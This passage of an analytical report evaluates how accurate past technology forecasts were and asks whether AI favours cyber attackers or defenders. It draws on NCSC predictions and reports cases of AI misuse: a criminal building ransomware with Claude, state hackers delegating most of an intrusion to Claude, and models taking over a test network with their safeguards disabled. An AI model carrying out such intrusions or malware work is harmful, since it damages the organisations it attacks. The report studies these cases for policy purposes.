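Social effects are harder to forecast partly because the forecast depends on more predictions, namely that the technology will work, that people will adopt it, and that they will use it in the expected way. If each prediction has a 70 percent chance of being right, given that the earlier ones were right, the chance that all three are right is about 34 percent (0.7³).

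The sociologist William Ogburn got the second step wrong. In 1946 he published a study of how aviation would affect 21 areas of life. Caslon Analytics' *forecasting* quotes his prediction that aviation would slightly reduce the number of births, because some families would have fewer children to afford an aircraft. His reasoning had some basis, since he had seen families postpone children to buy a car, but hardly any families bought aircraft.

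Market research often fails at the same step. Lucky (1991), in *Pondering the Unpredictability of the Sociotechnical System*, gives four examples from his own field, telecommunications. Market studies predicted that AT&T's Picturephone, a telephone with a screen, would spread like a contagious disease, but it flopped after going on sale in 1971 for about $125 a month. In many countries, companies tested services that brought news, shopping and banking into people's homes. Customers who had them free said they would pay about $10 a month, but most didn't. Businesses ignored the fax machine for decades and then suddenly all wanted one. An expensive study of the cellular phone predicted that only a small group of people would ever want one, whatever the price.

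Lucky concluded that the information needed for such forecasts doesn't exist until people have had the chance to buy the product. That is too pessimistic, partly because he picked four cases that had surprised people. Two of the failures he cited have also since become successes. He wrote in 1991 that the success of home information services was still in doubt, but within ten years the web had brought them to hundreds of millions of people. Video calls are now common too. The forecasters correctly predicted that people would want these things, but misjudged when and at what price. Timing still matters a great deal to a funder, because a defense that people adopt thirty years late may be useless.

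Other retrospective assessments traced a technology's effects without grading forecasts. *A retrospective technology assessment* (Coates and Finn, 1979) studied the transatlantic telegraph cable of 1866. Vary Coates later directed the OTA's study of office automation. *Water and Wastes* (Tarr, McCurley and colleagues, 1984) traced how American cities handled wastewater between 1800 and 1932 and the indirect effects of the systems they chose.

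The history of wastewater shows how an assessment of a defensive technology can miss harm to people it doesn't protect. American cities piped in clean water in the 19th century, and the extra water flooded their cesspools. They built sewers to carry the waste away, usually into the nearest river. The sewers made these cities cleaner, but towns downstream drank from the same rivers, and many had more typhoid until they began to filter and chlorinate their water. Many engineers had expected the rivers to dilute the sewage enough to make it safe. An assessor who considered only the effects on the city paying for a sewer would have recommended building it and missed the typhoid downstream.

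## How accurate are scored technology forecasts, and which methods did best?

Researchers have scored forecasts of new technology much more often than forecasts of its social effects. Accuracy scores for long-range forecasts range from 14 to 76 percent. Much of that gap comes from differences in what researchers counted as correct, so a score means little without its scoring rule. Nearly all of the forecasts were about the arrival of a technology.

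### The Army's forecasts of 1992

In the late 1980s the US Army asked the National Academy of Sciences to predict which technologies would matter most in ground warfare. The resulting study, STAR21, came out in 1992. Its forecasts extended about 15 years ahead in eight fields, from computing to weather science, and about 30 years ahead for basic research.

In 2008 the Army's chief scientist wanted to know how accurate STAR21's forecasts had been. For *An Assessment of the Science and Technology Predictions in the Army's STAR21 Report*, Lyons, Chait and Willcox (2008) interviewed senior Army scientists about the parts they knew best and sorted 104 topics into five groups. STAR21 was roughly right on about a quarter of the topics, including computer speed and biological sensors, and too optimistic about another quarter, including electromagnetic guns and target-recognition software. It was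 wrong on about a quarter, missed nearly a quarter entirely, and was too cautious about only a handful.

The scientists also graded each of the 19 sections, giving ten Bs, seven Cs and two Ds, and awarded about a C overall. Those grades sound better than a quarter right, but that fraction also depends on how the forecasts are counted. If missed topics are left out, about a third of the forecasts were right. If forecasts that named the right technology but the wrong speed also get half credit, the score is about a half.

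STAR21's most serious miss was the World Wide Web. It also overlooked the spread of wireless devices and the problem of keeping networks secure. Some of the other misses were less serious than they look, because most of the scientists read only the summary volume. Satellite navigation receivers, for example, came up in a separate volume on military systems.

The scientists graded the 30-year forecasts after only 16 years, so a few that they marked wrong still had time to come true. They also made forecasts of their own, including that the Army might have electromagnetic artillery by 2025, which did not happen.

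The National Research Council's *STAR 21* (1992) was also supposed to work out what the new technologies would mean for strategy, but the 2008 review didn't grade that part. Some of it was quite good. *STAR 21* predicted that enemies would study the 1991 Gulf War and look for ways to threaten heavy American casualties, as insurgents in Iraq did with roadside bombs after 2003. But it also predicted that dangerous opponents would buy sophisticated weapons, and the insurgents made many of their bombs out of old artillery shells. It said that the weapons of 20 years later would have "completely outmoded" those of the day, but in 2012 the Army still relied on improved versions of the tank and the attack helicopter it had used in the Gulf War.

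### Eighty-one forecasts for 2020

The best score comes from *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (2018), by Kott and Perconti, two leaders of the Army's main research laboratory. They collected 1990s forecasts about 2020 from a magazine article, a think-tank report, a book by the defense analyst Michael O'Hanlon, papers from an Army project and a novel by an Army intelligence officer. From these they extracted 81 statements, including one that a robotic ground vehicle would serve as a scout.

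Ten senior Army scientists then gave 637 ratings, from 0 for "not true at all" to 1 for "entirely true". A forecast counted as entirely true if anyone in the world had tested a finished prototype, offered the technology for sale or put it to use, even experimentally. When the scientists disagreed, Kott and Perconti chose the prevailing view, giving extra weight to those who knew the subject best. The average score was 0.76.

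Several of Kott and Perconti's choices probably raised the accuracy they measured. They left out statements too vague to rate, which is reasonable but removes a common kind of bad forecast. They also left out strategic questions and nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. And they didn't count technologies that nobody had predicted, an omission they call a profound limitation. Such technologies made up nearly a quarter of the topics in the STAR21 review.

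Kott and Perconti turned cautious statements, such as that a technology might be possible if research went well, into flat predictions that it would exist. This probably made the forecasters look less accurate, and it means nobody can tell from the scores whether they were too confident or not confident enough.

Some forecasts on the list contradict each other. O'Hanlon said no vehicle or aircraft would have an electromagnetic gun by 2020, but in the novel a flying gunship carries one.

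Kott and Perconti's 2025 paper for the NATO Defense College, *How accurate is forecasting of military technologies?*, puts the accuracy of such forecasts at "76% or better", depending on the definition. This seems to restate the earlier result, so it shouldn't count as a second success.

### One forecast under two rules

The lowest success rates come from *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013). In that study, 38 or 39 percent of forecasts looking ten years ahead or less succeeded, compared with 14 percent of longer-range forecasts. But its scoring rule was much stricter about dates. The predicted date could be off by no more than 30 percent of the time between the forecast and that date, so a forecast made in 1990 for 2000 succeeded only if the event happened between 1997 and 2003.

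For example, O'Hanlon predicted in about 1999 that by 2020 a drone would carry a laser designator, a device that marks a target for guided weapons. Fye and colleagues' rule allows an error of 30 percent of the forecast's horizon. For this 21-year forecast that is 6.3 years, so any date from late 2013 to early 2026 would count as correct. The United States was using such drones over Afghanistan by the end of 2001, so the forecast would fail under this rule.

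| When the drone arrives | Kott and Perconti's rule | Fye and colleagues' rule |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 (what happened) | Right | Wrong, because it came too early |
| 2016 | Right | Right |
| 2024 | Wrong, or partly right | Right |
| 2030 | Wrong, or partly right | Wrong |

Neither rule suits every purpose. A laboratory director deciding what to research can use a forecast that names the right technology, even if the technology arrives earlier than predicted. But an air defense planner who expected the drone in 2020 and faced it in 2001 would have been badly prepared. A forecast can also be right because it was easy to make. In this case, American engineers were already fitting laser designators to drones when O'Hanlon was writing.

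The strict rule can't explain all of the gap, because long-range forecasts did much better under the same rule in a larger study by Mullins, one of Fye's co-authors. *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins 2018) took forecasts from 16 documents, most of them published between 1964 and 1990, on subjects including population, energy and technology. Her team could check 435 of them, and 35 percent succeeded. The rate was 34 percent at ten years, 33 percent at 11 to 20 years and 36 percent beyond that. Technology forecasts alone succeeded 37 percent of the time.

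Success rates therefore don't always fall as the forecast horizon grows, partly because the scoring window widens from six years for a ten-year forecast to 18 years for a 30-year forecast. The choice of documents probably matters more. Three of Mullins's documents relied on numerical trends, and their success rates ranged from 20 percent for a United Nations report on agriculture to 68 percent for a NASA report on space.

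### Why computing looks easy to predict

Forecasts about information technology did better in several studies. In Kott and Perconti's study, they averaged 0.87, compared with 0.65 for physical technologies such as guns, armor and vehicles. Forecasts about weapons that fire at targets in plain view scored only 0.50. Fye and colleagues also found that forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate than others, but couldn't explain why from their data.

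An older set of forecasts has the same pattern. In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 innovations they considered very likely by 2000. For *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002), Richard Albright had eight experts rate each forecast from 1 (a remarkable prediction that came true) to 5 (a ridiculous one), and he counted a forecast as accurate if its average rating was 2 or lower. About 45 percent were accurate overall. The share was about 80 percent for computers and communication and no more than half in any other field.

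Kahn and Wiener had expected to do far better. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 percent of the estimates on the list. Luke Muehlhauser, who studied forecasting for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, takes this to mean that they expected nearly all of the innovations to happen, and concludes in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”* (2016) that they were hugely overconfident. Kahn and Wiener's book is ambiguous about how literally they meant the list, but his reading seems right.

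Albright thinks the computer forecasts did well because people could already see in 1967 that computing was getting steadily cheaper and more powerful. If so, anyone who assumed this trend would continue could have done nearly as well. None of these studies compared the forecasts with ones made that way, so they can't show how much of the success was due to skill.

The pattern also looks less reassuring in the STAR21 review, where the computing section got only a C, largely because the scientists counted what it had missed. Forecasters seem good at predicting which known information technologies will improve, but the biggest surprise of the 1990s came from the same field.

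### Comparing the methods

Trend extrapolation means measuring how fast something has changed and assuming it will keep changing in a similar way. In Mullins's study, forecasts that used numerical trends had a 48 percent success rate, the best of any method with more than a few forecasts. But they came from only three documents, and the method suits questions that are easier to forecast for other reasons. For example, the number of people living in cities changes slowly, and governments count them.

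Kott also recommends the method for weapons. In War on the Rocks, he points out that a combined measure of the performance of guns and similar weapons has grown fairly regularly for 700 years. A planner could use such a curve to predict how powerful guns will be in 2045. But generals before 1914 knew that rifles were firing faster, and many still thought this would help the attacker.

Expert judgment scored only 16 percent in Mullins's study, but nearly all of the 61 expert forecasts came from a single 1964 RAND Corporation report, an early Delphi survey in which experts answered several rounds of questions anonymously. Some of the report's forecasts were very hard to interpret. One was that soldiers would have a light, rocket-type weapon by 1984, although American troops had used the bazooka since 1942.

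Other Delphi surveys did better under more forgiving rules. Kott and Perconti describe one from 1981 in which experts predicted whether 18 possible developments in mental health care would happen over 30 years. They expected nine to happen and nine not to, and they were right about 13. Someone flipping coins would do at least that well about 5 percent of the time. This is decent evidence of skill, but mental health care doesn't involve opponents trying to defeat each other.

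Japan's government has run large Delphi surveys on science and technology about every five years since 1971. Its researchers later judged that roughly two-thirds of the forecasts in the early surveys had been at least partly realized, but far fewer had been fully realized. The measured accuracy of a Delphi survey therefore depends heavily on how much credit the scorer gives for partial success.

Fye and colleagues found that experts were best at predicting whether something would happen, while numerical methods were best at predicting when. This is probably the most useful result for choosing a method, because a forecaster could ask experts which technologies will arrive, then use trends to estimate the dates.

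Forecasting tournaments, which ask many people for probabilities and score everyone on the same questions, have the best designs but mostly cover short periods. The psychologist Philip Tetlock's later tournaments identified "superforecasters", people who consistently did much better than others. *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (Muehlhauser, 2019) reports that most of the questions in those tournaments had horizons of one to six months. An earlier Tetlock study of experts on politics and economics included horizons of up to 25 years, but the "long-term" results in his 2005 book were mostly for three to five years. Accuracy declined toward chance over that period, though less than people often say.

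| Method | What researchers tested it on | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical trends | Population, farming and space technology, at least ten years ahead | 48% within the date window |
| Expert judgment | Whether military technologies would exist by 2020 | 0.76, with partial credit |
| Expert judgment | Whether 100 innovations would happen by 2000 | About 45% |
| Delphi | When inventions and other developments would arrive (RAND, 1964) | About 16% within the date window |
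| Delphi | Whether 18 changes in mental health care would happen within 30 years | 72% |
| Tournaments | Mostly political and economic events within months or a few years | Better than chance, but weaker at longer horizons |

The percentages don't show which methods did best, because the questions and rules were so different. A fair comparison would have several groups use different methods on the same questions. Tournaments could do this for long-range technology forecasts, but the results would take ten or twenty years.

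### Forecasts of AI progress

Forecasts of when AI will arrive have a poor record. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, found that experts' predictions looked much like those of non-experts, and like earlier predictions that had already failed. Experts and non-experts both most often predicted that AI was 15 to 25 years away.

Recent tournaments have used more specific questions. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute recruited 169 superforecasters and experts in various fields for a tournament on threats to humanity. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scores their answers to 38 questions that had a result by the middle of 2025. The two groups were about equally accurate overall. But the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that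 both groups underestimated AI, the superforecasters by more. AI models scored much higher than either group expected on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading.

Some short-range forecasts were very accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares a survey's forecasts for 2025 with the results. The median forecast for FrontierMath, a test of extremely hard mathematics, was 40 percent, and the best result was 40.7 percent. But on Cybench, a test of hacking skills, the median forecast was 20 percentage points too low.

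Superforecasters often start from how frequently similar things have happened and adjust from there. This works well for elections and wars, but it can make them slow to believe in a trend that is speeding up.

Technology forecasts aren't always wrong in the same direction, so a funder can't correct them just by adding or subtracting five years. *On Optimism About New Military Technologies* gives several reasons why US military forecasts tend to be too optimistic, including program managers who exaggerate to get funding. STAR21 was too optimistic far more often than too cautious. But both Fye and colleagues and Mullins found that forecasts were about as likely to put an event too early as too late, and recent AI forecasts have predicted slower progress than occurred.

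AI systems may soon make forecasts much cheaper. ForecastBench scores people and AI systems on their predictions of events that haven't happened yet, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that several systems are now about as accurate as superforecasters. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions and so has an interest in the answer, disagrees. Its *Not So Fast* objects that the people in the comparison couldn't discuss or update their forecasts. Its *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* adds that most of the questions with results so far are short-range and have plenty of data. This second objection is important because doing well on such questions is weak evidence that an AI system, or a superforecaster, can judge which side a new weapon will favor in ten years.

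### From arrival to balance

Three of the five sources in Kott and Perconti's study predicted in the 1990s that swarms of armed drones would be able to destroy large numbers of ground targets. Armies now use armed drones to destroy enormous numbers of ground targets, so these sources predicted the technology's arrival very well. But someone who believed their forecast could still have expected drones to help the attacker, as many people did before 2022, or the defender, as small drones seem to have done at the front in Ukraine.

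When Kott and Perconti scored forecasts, they deliberately didn't require anyone to have used a technology in war or bought it in large numbers, because that depends on politics as well as technology. This makes sense for testing forecasts of a technology's arrival. But the balance between attackers and defenders depends largely on who buys a weapon, how many they buy and how well they use it.

Missing a technology also does more damage to a forecast of the offense-defense balance than to a forecast of individual technologies, because the omission can reverse the prediction of who wins. Suppose an expert in 1932 had correctly predicted the speed, range and bomb load of every bomber of 1940. The expert would get a perfect score under Kott and Perconti's rules, but could still have agreed with Stanley Baldwin that the bomber would always get through, because the forecast left out radar.

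A few items in the scored lists come close to being forecasts of the offense-defense balance. Kahn and Wiener predicted "inexpensive and reasonably effective" ground-based defense against ballistic missiles by 2000, and Albright's panel put this among the four worst of their 100 forecasts. STAR21 predicted that lasers on the ground or in space would shoot down missiles, and the Army's scientists judged that wrong. Both forecasts were too optimistic about defense, but two forecasts about the same unusually hard problem aren't much of a track record.

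Anyone who uses scores for predicting when technologies will arrive as evidence of skill at predicting whether they will favor defense has to explain why the second prediction follows from the first. For example, if quantum-safe encryption works and people install it, it blocks a known attack and gives attackers almost nothing, so a forecaster who is good at predicting arrival can say something useful about its effect. For software that finds security flaws, knowing that it will exist in three years leaves mostly unanswered whether it will help defenders more than attackers.

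### What a scored set of balance forecasts would need

Nobody seems to have published a large set of scored forecasts of the offense-defense balance. Muehlhauser's explanation of why old forecasts teach so little is a good guide to building one. Forecasters often used vague words, didn't say how confident they were, and had little reason to expect that anyone would check. Luu had the same problem when he scored well-known futurists in *Futurist predictions*. He gave the physicist Michio Kaku 3 percent for accuracy but found John Naisbitt's predictions too vague to score.

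A balance forecast has to name the attack, the people on each side and what counts as success. For example, a foundation could hire professional security testers every year and give them $50,000 each to try to break into 100 randomly chosen hospitals. Forecasters would give the probability that the testers get into more hospitals in 2030 than in 2027. Both sides could use any tools available at the time. The foundation would also have to record the hospitals' security spending, since the testers might fail more often only because that spending had doubled.

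This would measure the overall balance, but not any one technology's effect on it. To measure that effect, the foundation could give a new tool to a randomly chosen half of the hospitals and compare the two halves. If attackers can get the tool too, some of the testers should also have it. Uplift trials, which compare people with and without a technology's help, usually test only attackers or only defenders.

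Forecasts of a weapon's effect on war are harder to score, because nobody can repeat a war with and without the weapon. *Betting on blue* (Connable, 2026) argues that forecasters of land warfare lack adequate data on past battles, and it uses a new database of ground combat to show how better data could help. Pool had a similar problem with the telephone, because nobody had properly measured its effects.

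The forecasts would also need a simple rule for comparison. The Brier score, a common way to score a probability, is the squared difference between the probability and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. If seven out of ten new weapons help the attacker, someone who always gives a 70 percent chance that a weapon will do so gets 0.09 for each of the seven and 0.49 for each of the other three, an average of 0.21. Someone who always says 50 percent gets 0.25. An expert who averages 0.23 has done better than always saying 50 percent, but would have done better still by following the simple rule of always saying 70 percent.

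Detecting skill takes many questions. If an expert is right 65 percent of the time, a test needs about 85 questions to have a four-in-five chance of showing, at the usual 5 percent significance level, that the expert is better than a coin flip. It needs about 740 to show that the same expert is better than a rule that is right 60 percent of the time. The questions also have to be fairly independent, and a hundred questions about drones in one war might not be, because the answers could all depend on whether jamming works.

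Forecasters should also list the technologies they expect to matter, including possible countermeasures, so that a judge can later count the ones they missed. As with technology assessments, they should say what they expect under each policy a government is considering.

A funder doesn't have to wait ten years for the first results, because forecasts for one, two and five years would show fairly soon whether anyone beats the simple rules. Doing well at two years wouldn't prove much about ten, though. Historians could also check old claims about weapons. To avoid overrepresenting famous mistakes, they would have to choose the weapons from something like a complete list of what an army bought in a given year, before looking at what people had said about them. This wouldn't be a fair test of AI systems, because their training data includes how the wars turned out.

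## What was predicted for AI in cybersecurity and biology, and what has been observed?

There is no large set of scored forecasts about the balance between offense and defense, so the most useful current evidence is what officials and experts have predicted about AI. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, has published dated predictions about AI and cyberattacks since January 2024, most with probabilities attached. In biology, experts have given numerical forecasts and researchers have run a randomized trial. Nearly all of this work is about how much AI helps attackers.

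### What British officials predicted

The first assessment, the NCSC's *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, covered the next two years. Its probability terms follow a fixed scale shared by British intelligence analysts, on which "almost certain" means at least 95 percent, "highly likely" means 80 to 90 percent, and "unlikely" means 25 to 35 percent.

The NCSC wrote that AI would almost certainly increase the number and impact of cyberattacks. It expected AI to help most with social engineering (tricking people into revealing a password or opening a malicious file). It expected novices to gain the most because they started with little skill. It thought more advanced uses were unlikely before 2025.

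By May 2025, the NCSC was more worried about AI that finds software flaws and writes code to exploit them (*Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*). The two assessments cover different periods, so they don't contradict each other. But the first would have led a hospital to train staff to spot fake emails, and the second to work on installing updates faster.

The NCSC didn't predict in either assessment whether attackers or defenders would gain more from AI overall. In 2024 it expected defenders' use of AI to offset some of the harm, and said more work was needed to understand how much. In 2025 it predicted a "digital divide" between systems that keep up with AI-assisted attackers and a large share that don't.

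### How the predictions turned out

The table restates six of the claims so that someone can mark them.

| Prediction | Chance the NCSC gave | Evidence by December 2026 | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024: AI will increase the number and impact of attacks within two years | At least 95% | Many AI-assisted attacks, but no good count of how many extra attacks AI caused | Probably right |
| 2024: Attackers will use AI in more advanced ways before 2025 | 25–35% | No well-known case from 2024 | Right to doubt it |
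| 2024: With malware, exploits and moving through networks, AI will help only attackers who are already capable | 80–90% | By August 2025 a criminal with little skill was selling ransomware made with AI | Wrong |
| 2025: AI will add to attacks by improving existing methods, without creating new kinds | 80–90% | In November 2026 the NCSC saw attackers exploiting only familiar weaknesses | Right so far |
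| 2025: AI will shorten the time between the disclosure of a flaw and attacks on it | At least 95% | Several governments say so, but the time was already falling | Probably right |
| 2025: Someone will develop fully automated advanced attacks by 2027 | 25–35% | AI models managed one in a test with no defenders | Undecided |

The clearly wrong prediction was about novices. Anthropic reported in August 2025 that a criminal who seemed unable to write working malware without AI had used its Claude model to build and sell ransomware. If "highly likely" means 85 percent, the prediction has a Brier score of 0.72, almost three times the 0.25 for a 50 percent forecast (lower is better).

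A table in the same NCSC document gives some support to the opposite prediction. It lists a "moderate uplift" in malware and exploits for less-skilled attackers and only a "minimal uplift" for organized criminals. Readers could therefore judge the assessment right or wrong depending on which page they quote.

The agency's prediction about social engineering was more accurate. In a 2024 experiment by Fred Heiding and colleagues, 54 percent of people who received phishing emails written by AI clicked the link. The rate was the same for emails written by human experts and 12 percent for ordinary spam. A novice using AI could therefore match an expert at this one task, while an expert using AI mainly saved time.

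The first prediction is hard to score because nobody knows how many attacks there would have been without AI. Ten months after making the prediction, the NCSC (2024) wrote in its annual review that criminals were using AI to increase the volume and impact of attacks. This is relevant evidence, but it comes from the agency that made the prediction.

The agency's incident counts don't help much either. It recorded 89 "nationally significant" incidents in the year to August 2024 and 204 in the following year. Constantin (2026), in *NCSC annual review*, reports 80 for the year after that. The prediction would have looked successful in 2025, but it looks like a failure if judged only by the newest count.

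The definition may also have changed. In 2026, NCSC head Richard Horne told a conference that the rate was holding fairly steady at four a week, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency handling four major incidents a week* (2026). That is about 200 a year, which is hard to reconcile with 80.

Even a consistent count of incidents would combine the number of attempts with their success rate. If attackers make 1,000 serious attempts and 8 percent succeed, there are 80 incidents. If AI lets them make 2,000 attempts while better defenses cut the success rate to 4 percent, there are still 80. Each attack is half as likely to succeed, but the victims are no better off, and the count shows neither the increase in attempts nor the improvement in defenses.

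### The rise in AI-assisted attacks

On June 22, 2026, the intelligence agencies of the Five Eyes countries (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, Britain and the United States) warned that advanced AI would probably increase cyber risk over the coming months, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Five Eyes on AIs* (2026).

Software companies issued record numbers of patches over the summer, but in September *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that nobody had yet seen a comparable rise in attacks. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported the same in early November. Three weeks later the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September.

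These statements can all be true. If criminals who used to work by hand switch to AI, the number of AI-assisted attacks goes up even if the total doesn't. The Five Eyes agencies probably deserve some credit, but the NCSC gave no figures, so nobody outside government can tell how much.

The new attacks show how a forecast's wording can decide its score. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) describes "agentic offensive frameworks", software that lets AI agents carry out much of an attack. Security testers developed such tools for legitimate use. According to the NCSC, the agents work faster than people, search exhaustively and cost little, but they are noisy and easy to detect. They also exploit nothing new.

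Anthropic had described a more skilled operation a year earlier, in which Chinese state-sponsored hackers used Claude against about 30 organizations. The AI did 80 to 90 percent of the work, and people made a few key decisions. That fits the NCSC's 2025 view that skilled people would have to stay involved. The agency also doubted that there would be "fully automated, end-to-end advanced cyber attacks" in the period "to 2027". Whether it was right will depend on what counts as advanced and whether the period ends at the start or the end of that year.

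A simple rule, that attackers would use a helpful new tool for jobs they were already doing, would have done about as well in 2024 as the NCSC on most of these claims. It would have got the first, fourth and probably fifth predictions right. Some of the agency's newer forecasts are even safer. The NCSC's *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion* (2026) extends its assessment to 2028, and the agency now thinks it highly likely that China and Russia will routinely use AI in cyber operations by then. But it had already written in January 2024 that all types of attackers were using AI to some degree. The NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) adds the uncontroversial forecast that AI is unlikely to fundamentally change attackers' goals.

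### Why finding flaws faster isn't enough

AI finds many more flaws than people used to. Horne said in November 2026 that big technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update, and that the Linux kernel project had patched more than a thousand in a month. The Linux figure overstates the danger, because the project counts almost any bug that might affect security. Project DROMOS, a British government trial, used AI on live government networks and found hundreds of possible security problems, some of them critical.

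Finding a software flaw doesn't protect anyone until someone writes a patch and users install it. Publishing the patch can make things worse for a while, because attackers can compare the old and new versions to see what changed. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Advisory on Risks associated with Frontier AI Models* (2026) says AI can reportedly cut the work of finding a flaw and writing an exploit from months to hours. A hospital, for example, still has to test the update and find a time to restart its machines.

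Older figures give a rough idea of how quickly attackers exploit flaws and how quickly defenders fix them. The security company Mandiant found that attackers took an average of 32 days to exploit a newly disclosed flaw in 2021 and 2022, but only five in 2023. Most of this drop came too early for AI to have caused it. Verizon's 2025 report on data breaches found that organizations took a median of 32 days to fix serious flaws in devices that connect their networks to the internet, and that they fully fixed only about half of these flaws.

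Suppose a hospital installs each patch after 32 days and attackers have an exploit after five. Each flaw leaves the hospital exposed for 27 days. Now suppose AI cuts the attackers' time to one day and triples the number of patches:

| | Patches | Days exposed for each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 1 | 32 − 5 = 27 | 27 |
| With AI, hospital unchanged | 3 | 32 − 1 = 31 | 93 |
| With AI, faster hospital | 3 | 10 − 1 = 9 | 27 |

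The hospital has to install patches in 10 days instead of 32 to be no more exposed than before. This is only an illustration, because attackers never exploit most flaws and the figures come from different sets of flaws. It also leaves out the benefit of finding a flaw before an attacker secretly does. For a web browser that updates itself within a day or two, this benefit may easily outweigh the added risk. For an old medical scanner whose manufacturer has stopped issuing patches, disclosing more flaws mainly helps attackers.

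The Record reports that the NCSC warned organizations in May 2026 to prepare for a "patch wave", because delays in patching would raise the risk while people were finding so many flaws. Its chief, Horne, predicted in June that attackers would probably use AI by 2028 to exploit known flaws in old technology at scale, according to RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*. But he thinks AI could have a positive effect overall in the long run if suppliers use it to find flaws in their own products, according to Digital Watch's *UK’s NCSC chief warns frontier AI will speed up cybersecurity threats*.

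AI can also help write patches. In the August 2025 final of the AI Cyber Challenge, run by the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, systems built by seven teams had to find and fix software flaws without human help. The organizers had planted flaws in widely used open-source software. The systems found 54 of them and patched 43, compared with 22 and 15 in the semifinal a year earlier. They also found 18 flaws that the organizers had not planted.

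This was a very good result for defenders. The systems took about 45 minutes on average to produce a patch, so writing patches may soon stop being the slow part of fixing a flaw. The contest didn't test whether maintainers would accept the patches or how long hospitals would take to install them.

### Two judgments from one agency

British officials have recently made real balance judgments, and they seem to point in opposite directions.

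In September 2026 Dave Chismon, an NCSC chief technology officer, argued that AI would help attackers more than defenders for now. An attacker can easily tell whether an exploit has worked, and AI agents are good at tasks with such clear feedback. A defender often can't tell whether a change has prevented an attack. Defenders also have to change systems that people are using, so a bad patch can cause an outage. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers.

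Six weeks later the NCSC's annual review concluded that the "structural advantage will remain with defenders" because they own their systems and can monitor them, change them and decide what counts as normal behavior. It added that this advantage "is not a given" and requires investment and discipline.

The two views are compatible if attackers gain first and defenders gain later. But neither includes a date, and the second depends on defenders investing enough. If British companies are in a much worse position in 2030, the agency can say that they invested too little.

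The arguments on both sides are older than these officials' statements. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* collects nine arguments that cyberspace favors attackers and nine that it favors defenders. Chismon's points closely match two of the arguments for attackers, that defense has to be reliable and that it involves more bureaucracy. The annual review's points match two of the arguments for defenders, that they shape the digital terrain and can observe their own networks. Officials and scholars can make a good case for either side by choosing from these lists.

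In the paper, Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University asks how AI would affect each argument. He considers five levels of AI progress, from today's abilities to AI that breaks what seem to be hard limits, and three levels of access, from tightly controlled to available to everyone. He also distinguishes six kinds of attacker, including governments, criminals and thrill seekers, and several kinds of target. Even without the targets, there are 90 combinations.

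Lohn concludes that cyberspace is too varied for a single answer about whether AI will favor offense or defense. This is probably right. His framework is useful for checking whether a forecaster has overlooked something, but it doesn't show how heavily to weigh nine arguments against nine others. The costs that might settle this are very uncertain, and Lohn reports once finding estimates of an attack's cost that differed by a factor of a million.

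The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) also leaves open whether AI favors offense or defense, though it cites one study that finds it favors offense. It warns that work on defensive AI could shift the balance in unpredictable ways. If a foundation buys hospitals a better tool for finding security flaws, criminals can also get hold of it, as they did with the security testers' tools.

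### Testing only one side

The strongest recent evidence of what AI can do comes from a test with no defenders. Britain's AI Security Institute built a simulated company network called Zero Energy, designed with the NCSC to follow many good security practices. Unlike earlier networks of this kind, it had no deliberate way in.

KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra took over the network in all 12 attempts. The slightly older GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 attempts it could finish, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168, and its fastest success took a little over five hours.

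In *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), the NCSC called the result "a significant step up in cyber capability" but said the test didn't prove that AI could reliably break into any well-protected organization. Nobody was watching the network or responding to the attack, and a configuration error had given the models more access than the institute intended. The institute had also switched off the safeguards that normally limit what these models will do. However, it called its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", and many real companies are less careful than the fictional one.

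The test measures what an attack costs, $168, but not what a company would have to spend to stop it, and the balance between offense and defense depends on both. The defender might be doing well if an ordinary monitoring service would have noticed the agent within an hour and disconnected it, but most companies are in trouble if stopping it would take a large team working around the clock.

DARPA's contest measured the defensive side. Its systems cost about $152 per task, close to the cost of a successful attack on Zero Energy. The ratio of the two costs, 1.1, is meaningless because repairing a planted flaw in open-source software doesn't stop an agent from taking over a company's network.

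Suppose testers instead try to break into 100 hospitals, with and without AI on each side, and get these invented results:

| | Hospitals without AI | Hospitals with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers without AI | 20 break-ins | 10 break-ins |
| Attackers with AI | 50 break-ins | 25 break-ins |

Testing attackers alone would show that AI raises break-ins from 20 to 50, and testing defenders alone would show that it halves them. When both sides have AI, break-ins rise from 20 to 25, so AI slightly favors the attackers. If only half of the hospitals adopt AI for defense, the number rises to about 38. So the balance between attackers and defenders also depends on how fast defenders adopt AI, which no laboratory test can measure.

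### What experts expected in biology

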